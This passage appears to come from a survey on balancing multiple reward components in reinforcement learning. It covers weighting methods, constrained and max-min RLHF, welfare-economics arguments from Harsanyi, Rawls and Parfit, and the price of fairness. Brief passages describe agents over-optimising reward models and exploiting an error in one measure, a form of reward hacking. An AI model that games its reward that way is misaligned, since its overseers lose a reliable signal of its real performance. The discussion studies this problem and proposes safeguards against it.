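Following this signal raises the sum of the logarithms of the returns. A model that mixes A and C would therefore move to (5, 2.14), with a gap of 2.86, wherever it started on that edge. Of the methods so far, this is the only one that reliably helps a lagging component here. It still sets no limit on the gap, and like the Nash product, it depends on where each reward's zero point is set. He et al. add a constant to rewards that can be negative, and acknowledge that this compresses the CVs. A reward that the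 model almost never earns also gets a very large weight, even if the model has no way to earn it more often.

In tests by He and colleagues, SAW helped the model learn correct formatting faster once it had mostly learned to make the right tool calls. Overall accuracy was 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO or GDPO alone. They averaged four evaluations of each trained model, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. SAW lengthened each training step by less than 3%, while the gradient-based weights of Lu and colleagues lengthened it by 159% to 189%. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time.

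### When some objectives fall as others rise

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) report that training often improves some objectives while making others worse. They compared seven existing methods, including fixed weights, Lagrange multipliers, a Chebyshev rule and gradient-based dynamic weights, using rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On some models, every method showed this interference. Some methods quickly reduced accuracy while making answers shorter and clearer, and others kept accuracy high at the expense of conciseness and clarity. However, a different model with 1.7 billion parameters could improve on all three objectives under the same training procedures.

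Lu and Jiang explain the short-term changes with a covariance law. If s is the combined score that training maximises, a small update of size η changes the return on component k by approximately

η·Cov(r_k, s),

averaged over prompts. A component improves if the answers with high combined scores also tend to score well on that component. Under a plain sum, C has a lower total than A but a higher reward on component 2, so in a mixture of A and C the covariance for component 2 is negative and its return falls. The covariances depend on which answers the model currently gives, so a component can improve early in training and decline later.

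The law also predicts that when component 1 leads, the next small update widens the gap if Cov(r₁ − r₂, s) is positive. The gap can widen even when both components are improving, so a designer who checks only that no component is falling may miss it.

Lu and Jiang's Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation sets a minimum covariance for each reward component and raises the weight of any component whose covariance falls below it. In their experiments, the minimum was 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for the other two components. The method gave the best accuracy on the model that could improve on all three components. On the other two models, its accuracy was sometimes slightly below that of the multiplier method, but its answers were shorter and clearer.

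The method prevents losses that a better update could avoid, but it cannot remove a real conflict between the components. In a mixture of A and C, no weighted sum of the two components has positive covariance with both, because the two covariances always have opposite signs or are both zero. The targets also apply to the direction of change, not the level reached.

Covariances don't explain why models differ, but Lu and Jiang's further analysis suggests that training can stall when a model gives too little probability to the best answer, when the combined score barely separates that answer from the others, or when changes that help one part of an answer undo changes to another. All the language-model experiments so far used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how often larger models show the same interference.

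### Caps and minimums on the returns

Some methods limit the returns themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Past a certain score, further gains on the reward model no longer mean better answers. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with several reward models at once. They found that the score at which quality starts to fall depends on how the reward models are correlated, so a designer can't find it for each model separately. Their method uses Lagrange multipliers to keep each reward model's score from passing this threshold, and one version searches for the thresholds during training.

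These caps address Goodhart's law directly, because the agent has no reason to keep raising a component once its score is no longer informative. They limit divergence only indirectly. In the running example, capping component 1 at 5 gives returns of (5, 2.14) when the agent maximises the total. If no return can be negative, capping both components at 5 also limits the gap between them to 5. But a cap doesn't help a lagging component if the effort it frees can't improve that component. In that case, the designer needs a floor. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses multipliers to enforce one, maximising helpfulness subject to a safety requirement.

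In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the max-min rule to groups of people who want different things from a model. They prove that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method therefore sorts the comparisons into groups, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the average reward of the group with the lowest average. In tests with GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model, they report that win rates rose by more than 16% on average over ordinary RLHF, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without harming the majority.

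The max-min rule again requires a common scale, because applying it means judging whether one group is better off than another. Researchers can't learn this from comparisons between answers, since adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change which answers its reward model predicts people will prefer. They have to adopt a convention for comparing groups, such as giving a reference model's answers an average score of zero.

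Later work changes either the rule or the groups. *Projection Optimization*, the 2025 method based on power means, covers several groups of users as well as several objectives. *RVPO* applies its soft minimum to each answer's standardised rewards. The lowest of these is for the objective on which the answer does worst relative to other answers, which may not be the objective on which the model's return is lowest. The 2026 work on group distributionally robust optimisation for reasoning directs training towards groups of difficult problems instead of groups of people.

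### Asking a model to balance objectives

Training is not the only way to seek balance. A user can also describe several objectives in a prompt and ask the model to balance them. *BioBlue* (2025), which Pihlakas co-wrote, tests how well language models do this over many steps. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, received the current state as text and chose the next action. There were four kinds of task:

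- harvesting a renewable resource without exhausting it;
- keeping one quantity near a target;
- keeping several quantities near their targets;
- collecting several goods, each with diminishing returns, so that a balanced collection scores best.

The models often acted sensibly for many steps and appeared to understand the instructions. Later in a run, they often drifted into ignoring the targets, repeating their own earlier patterns or maximising one objective without limit. These failures consistently resembled those of an agent that maximises a single quantity, so *BioBlue* argues that they were not just confusion. Missing information is also an unlikely explanation, because the tasks stated the objectives and reported progress on each one.

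The experiments don't establish what causes the drift. The researchers did not train the models on these tasks, so they couldn't test whether training on a sum of rewards produces the behaviour or whether a balancing rule would prevent it. The two named models are small and date from 2024, and making a long series of numerical choices is an unusual use of a language model. The practical lesson for designers is to measure every objective throughout a long run, because a model that balances them well at first may stop doing so later.

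## What does equality between components cost, and when is it worth paying?

In the running example, action A earns a total of 10 and the balanced action C earns 6. An agent that chooses C gives up 40% of the largest possible total so that component 2 gets 3 instead of 0. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether this sacrifice is justified when the returns belong to different people, but only some of their arguments carry over to reward components.

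### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The best-known argument for a sum is the aggregation theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. For reward components, it has three premises:

- Each component ranks policies by their average return.
- The overall ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence.
- If two policies have the same average return on every component, the overall ranking treats them as equally good. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

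The overall ranking therefore orders policies by the score c + w₁·J₁ + … + w_K·J_K, where c and the weights are fixed.

The idea of the proof is short. By Pareto indifference, the overall score can depend only on the list of average returns, so it is some function f(J). By expected utility theory, the score of a lottery between two policies is the average of their scores. If the lottery picks J with probability p and J′ otherwise, then

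f(pJ + (1 − p)J′) = p·f(J) + (1 − p)·f(J′).

A function that satisfies this equation for every lottery has no curvature, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. Danan and colleagues, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that these premises still allow negative weights. Excluding them requires that the overall ranking also place one policy at least as high as another whenever every component does.

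A rule that favours equality must violate one of the premises. The welfare of averages violates independence, while average welfare satisfies it but violates Pareto indifference, because it can rank one lottery above another even when both give every component the same average return.

The theorem excludes only rules that give a component more weight because it has fallen behind. It doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights select A, but a weight of 0.28 on component 1 selects C.

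Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, describe expected utility theory as the foundation of the theorem. A well-known objection is that utility in this theory describes how someone chooses between gambles and may not measure how well off they are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. Suppose a person's welfare equals their income, but they judge gambles by the average square root of income. Harsanyi's sum then adds up square roots, so it favours equal incomes. Similarly, if 10 units of electricity are worth less than twice as much as 5, the reward function for electricity should reflect that before a designer adds it to another reward function.

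### When components discount the future differently

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for value functions, which give the expected return from each state. In this version, the weights must be the same in every state. Pitis adds that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities, so it fails if two people disagree about how likely a flood is.

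Summing reward components causes problems when they have different discount factors. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Sum of the two returns |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
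| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the agent faces the same choice at every step, so it keeps playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that when discount factors can differ, no overall ranking that ignores the past can both satisfy Harsanyi's premises and ensure that the agent follows its plans.

The remedy is to multiply each component's weight by its own discount factor after every step. At the second step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on scores 2.70 and playing once more scores 2.68, so the agent works. The agent has to remember only one extra number per component, but even a sum may then depend on history.

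It can also cause neglect of play, whose weight relative to work falls to about 0.3% of its starting value after ten steps. Pitis therefore suggests letting the weights drift back towards their starting values, which gives up some consistency so that later preferences also count.

### Rawls and the priority view

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that adding up people's welfare treats society as if it were a single person. Someone may reasonably accept a painful treatment now for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. But if one person suffers the loss and another gets the gain, nothing compensates the first. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible.

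Harsanyi had already used this kind of thought experiment, as *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out, and reached a different conclusion. If someone has an equal chance of ending up in either position, A averages 5 and C averages 3, so A is the better choice. Rawls held that people behind the veil have no basis for such probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes. These conditions are plausible when the worst outcome is slavery or destitution, but much less so when the worst outcome is that a robot walks a little less smoothly.

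Derek Parfit described a less extreme position, the *priority view*, in which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but equality has no value in itself. A designer can express this view by adding up u(J₁), u(J₂) and so on, where each extra unit of return raises u by less than the one before. The power and exponential rules have this form. The generalised Gini rule and gap limits don't, because under them the value of raising one component depends on how it compares with the others.

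### How much loss does each rule accept?

In 1975, the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. He asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. In the running example, moving from A towards C takes 7 units from component 1 for every 3 it adds to component 2, so 57% is lost.

If a rule allows a loss of up to r units on one component to gain one unit on another, the largest leak it allows is 1 − 1/r. The table applies this to a small transfer from component 1 to component 2, starting at (6.5, 1.5).

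| Rule | Largest acceptable leak |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | none |
| Gini, w₁ = 2/3 | 50% |
| Power, α = 0.5 | 52% |
| Gini, w₁ = 0.75 | 67% |
| Nash product | 77% |
| Power, α = 2 | 95% |
| Exponentials, k = 1 | 99.3% |
| Max-min rule | anything below 100% |
| Gap limit below 5 | 100% or more |

The rules that accept a leak of more than 57% move from (6.5, 1.5) towards C, and the others move towards A.

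Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent extends this comparison to whole outcomes. With an inequality aversion of 0.5, A is as good as an outcome with 2.5 on each component, which totals 5. Someone with that aversion would therefore accept losing up to half of A's total for equality. C's total is only 40% lower than A's, so they should prefer C. In general, an equal outcome is better than an unequal one exactly when switching to it loses a smaller share of the total than Atkinson's measure of inequality for the unequal outcome.

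### The levelling-down objection

A gap limit can lower component 1 without raising component 2, as when it forces the agent to choose (1, 1) over (5, 2). Parfit raised a similar objection to the view that equality is good in itself. That view implies that making better-off people worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody.

Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that a change can improve things in one respect and still make them worse overall. A generalised Gini rule with weights of 0.75 on the lower component and 0.25 on the higher works this way, because it ranks outcomes by their total minus half the gap. The score is 5.5 for (5, 2) and 2 for (1, 1), so equality counts but doesn't justify the loss in moving from the first outcome to the second.

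Temkin also rejects the assumption that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Many people think it is bad when the wicked prosper, for instance, even if that harms nobody. Other egalitarians point out that inequality between people often has bad effects, such as letting some dominate others, so reducing it does help the worse-off.

These replies are less convincing for reward components. A gap between a robot's speed and its energy use doesn't let anyone dominate anyone else, and the designer can include any bad effects of the gap in the rewards. The priority view avoids the objection because under that view a loss is never an improvement.

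### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price as

(largest possible total − total of the fair outcome) / largest possible total.

The table shows the return lost to equality for several policies in the running example, first in the original units and then with each component divided by its own best return.

| Policy | Returns | Price in original units | Price after scaling |
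|---|---|---|---|
| A (highest original total) | (10, 0) | 0% | 4.8% |
| Max-min rule | (3, 3) | 40% | 0% |
| Gap at most 1 | (3.7, 2.7) | 36% | 0.5% |
| Nash product | (5, 2.14) | 29% | 1.4% |
| Equal shares of each component's best | (5.17, 2.07) | 28% | 1.5% |

Most of the apparent loss in total return from equalising the components comes from their different units. Component 1 can reach 10 and component 2 only 4, so the original total mostly measures component 1. After scaling, C has the highest total, and even the policy that equalises the scaled returns falls only 1.5% short of it.

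The percentage loss also depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to both returns raises A's total to 30 and C's to 26, which lowers C's loss relative to A from 40% to 13%. When returns can be negative, as penalties are, the percentage may have no useful meaning.

Whether the scaled figures are the right ones depends on what the numbers measure. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) accepts scaling when the numbers represent only each party's preferences, but rejects it when a unit means the same thing for everyone. For kidney transplants, for example, planners measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, and dividing each patient's benefit by the most that patient could gain would hide real differences between patients.

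### Worst-case bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues also prove how high the price can get. They assume that returns are non-negative and that the set of achievable returns is closed, bounded and convex, so that a mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. If all n components have the same best return, the price is at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash product;
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

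Their version of max-min fairness compares components by their returns, each taken as a share of that component's best return, and breaks ties as leximin does. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* improves the Nash bound, for example from 8.6% to 6.7% with two components. The table uses the improved bound.

| Components | Nash product | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 44.4% |
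| 10 | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

A simple frontier reaches the 11.1% bound. Suppose component 2 falls linearly from 1 to 0.5 as component 1 rises from 0 to 1. The highest total is 1.5, at (1, 0.5). The equal point, (2/3, 2/3), has a total of 4/3, which is 11.1% lower.

The bounds rise with the number of components because one component can compete with many others at once. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this with a communication network of three links in a row. Three users each need a different link, and two more users each need all three. Total traffic is highest, at 3, when each short-distance user gets a full link and the long-distance users get nothing. Max-min fairness gives all five users a third of a link's capacity, for a total of 5/3. This is 44% below the maximum because each unit of long-distance traffic displaces three units of short-distance traffic.

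Unequal best returns can further increase the loss in total return. For the running example's best returns of 10 and 4, the improved Nash bound on this loss is 30%. A straight frontier from (10, 0) to (0, 4) reaches the bound, because the Nash product is largest at (5, 2). The running example loses slightly less, 29%, because C lies above that line. For max-min fairness, the bound from Bertsimas and colleagues is 37.8%, and equalising the shares in the running example loses 28%. C can exceed this bound, with a loss of 40%, because it equalises the original returns and not the shares.

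These bounds can fail when the agent can't randomise. Suppose the only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01). A deterministic agent that maximises the minimum gets a total of 0.02 instead of 1, so it loses 98% of the possible total. An agent that randomises equally between the first two options averages (0.5, 0.5) and loses nothing, although each run still leaves one component with zero. A designer who needs balance in every run therefore can't rely on the bounds.

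### People, values and imperfect measures

Whether equality is worth a given loss in total reward depends on what the components stand for. If they stand for people, the arguments from Rawls and Parfit apply directly, and so does the case for fair lotteries. Fairness also matters for a practical reason, which is that people and companies can refuse to cooperate with a plan they consider unfair. Bertsimas and colleagues discuss proposals to reschedule flights so that delays cost the airline industry less in total. Aviation authorities had not used most of these proposals, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. This practical reason doesn't apply to a component such as a reward for energy efficiency.

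If the components are one person's different values, that person gets both the gains and the losses, so Rawls's objection about uncompensated losses does not apply. The case for balance then depends on what the person wants. For example, someone with plenty of food and nothing to drink has a good reason to prioritise drink.

But the case for a sum is weaker here too. Pareto indifference requires a fair coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) to be as good as one between (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is reasonable if the components are the returns of two people who each care only about their own. But if the components are food and drink, a person who needs both to survive should prefer the first toss. A designer can represent that need by applying a suitable welfare function to each run's returns.

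If the components are imperfect measures of one underlying value, equality between them doesn't matter in itself, but a growing gap may be a useful warning. If two measures usually agree and then move apart during training, the agent may be exploiting an error in one of them. Capping the suspicious measure, or pausing training so a person can inspect it, addresses this more directly than forcing the two measures to be equal.

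The number of components raises a related problem. Suppose a designer lists component 2 more than once.

| Copies of component 2 | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Minimum for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0, 0, 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0, 0, 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0, 0, 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 0, 0, 3 |

As copies are added, the option with the highest sum changes from A to B, while the max-min rule always selects C. Copies that stand for different people with the same interests should each count, which favours the sum, but repeats of a single concern shouldn't change the result, which favours the minimum.

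However, the minimum is sensitive to a different way of splitting a component, so neither rule can make up for a badly chosen list of components. If the designer splits component 2 into two equal halves, the sum doesn't change, but C's returns become (3, 1.5, 1.5) and the max-min choice moves to about (1.71, 3.43) in the original two components.

### Can a weighted average replace the minimum?

When a designer isn't sure which reward function is correct, the agent could maximise either the minimum of the candidates or their probability-weighted average. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues for the average. Anyone who recommends the minimum needs a reason to expect it to work well, and once they can state that reason, they can build it into the candidate functions. The average then accounts for it and can also weigh it against other considerations.

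In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot can move between left, middle and right squares. One candidate reward function gives it 1 for each turn on the left, and the other gives it 1 for each turn on the right. If the left candidate has a probability of 50.1%, the robot maximises the average by going left and staying there forever, even though the right candidate is almost as probable. Before anyone knows which candidate will turn out to be more probable, a policy of committing to that one has a higher expected return under both candidates than moving back and forth, because moving back and forth uses turns in the middle, where neither candidate gives a reward.

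The result changes if each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last. Armstrong uses a reward of 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns the robot has already spent there. The best policy then keeps returning to both squares, as long as neither probability is zero. Armstrong thinks people fear one-sided outcomes because they know their values have diminishing returns, so that doubling the friendship in the world wouldn't make up for losing all the fun.

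In the running example, let p be the probability that component 1 is the correct measure of value, with component 2 correct otherwise. If value is proportional to return, C has the highest average value only when p is between 0.25 and 0.30. If value is the square root of return, the averages are 3.16p for A, 2(1 − p) for B and 1.73 for C, so C is best when p is between about 0.13 and 0.55. The agent then chooses C, the balanced action, over a much wider range of beliefs, even though it is still maximising an average.

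Armstrong also argues that an agent that maximises the minimum can be extremely wasteful. Suppose exactly one of a trillion trillion variables is essential, but nobody knows which. The agent would treat them all as essential. If one is already in a disastrous state, the agent would sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of repairing it.

The most important reply is that designers who build diminishing returns into an average have to estimate how quickly returns diminish, and small doubts about that estimate can dominate the result. Suppose A earns 10,000 on component 1, and the designer is 99% sure that value is the square root of return and 1% sure that it is proportional to return. If component 1 is the correct measure, the square root contributes 99 to A's score and the unlikely alternative contributes 100. The minimum doesn't need these estimates. Armstrong accepts that the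 minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down their own trade-offs, though he thinks a well-constructed average is likely to be safer overall.

Optimisation pressure is another reason for caution. An agent that maximises an average can do well with a policy that gets an extremely high score from one faulty candidate. To do well on the minimum, it needs a reasonably high score from every candidate, so a single inflated score doesn't help. A designer could try to protect an average by discounting extreme scores, but would have to decide in advance which scores count as extreme. Neither method helps if all the candidates omit something important, as Armstrong acknowledges and as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows for a single objective.

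Armstrong's argument is therefore strong against treating the minimum as an ideal, but weaker against using it as a safeguard when designers can't estimate the trade-offs. It also doesn't settle what to do when the components represent different people's interests, because those interests all matter, whereas candidate reward functions may be rival guesses of which at most one is right.

### When no single ranking seems acceptable

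Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, questions whether an agent that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives should have one complete ranking of outcomes at all. His argument uses impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theorem, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four principles:

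- Some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make an outcome worse.
- If a population has a better-off group and a sufficiently large worse-off group, giving everyone the same welfare, at a level between the two, doesn't make the outcome worse.
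- Of two equally large populations with no inequality, the one with higher welfare is better.

Each principle is plausible, but together they lead to a contradiction. Start with the very happy population from the first principle. Make everyone slightly happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Then give everyone the same welfare, just above that of the added people, and finally raise it slightly while keeping it very low. None of these steps makes the outcome worse and the last one improves it, so the final population is better than the first. But the first principle ranks the original population at least as high.

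Eckersley argues that the problem isn't solved by a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare, a softened minimum, or a vote among moral theories. He proposes including uncertainty in the agent's objective. The agent could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but being uncertain about just one of the four principles isn't enough, because the other three would still settle the comparison. It could instead assign a probability to each ranking. In a cycle of four comparisons, at least one principle then has a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

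These theorems depend on comparing populations of different sizes. An agent with a fixed list of reward components doesn't face that problem, because a weighted sum of the components' returns ranks every outcome consistently. The theorems matter more for systems whose decisions affect who will exist. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other objectives, such as freedom and knowledge, but says researchers have studied these much less.

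His proposal can still be useful when designers can't agree on how much equality matters. Lorenz dominance already provides a partial ranking. In the running example, it places both A and C above B without ranking A against C. An agent that follows it would rule out B and ask a person to choose between the other two.
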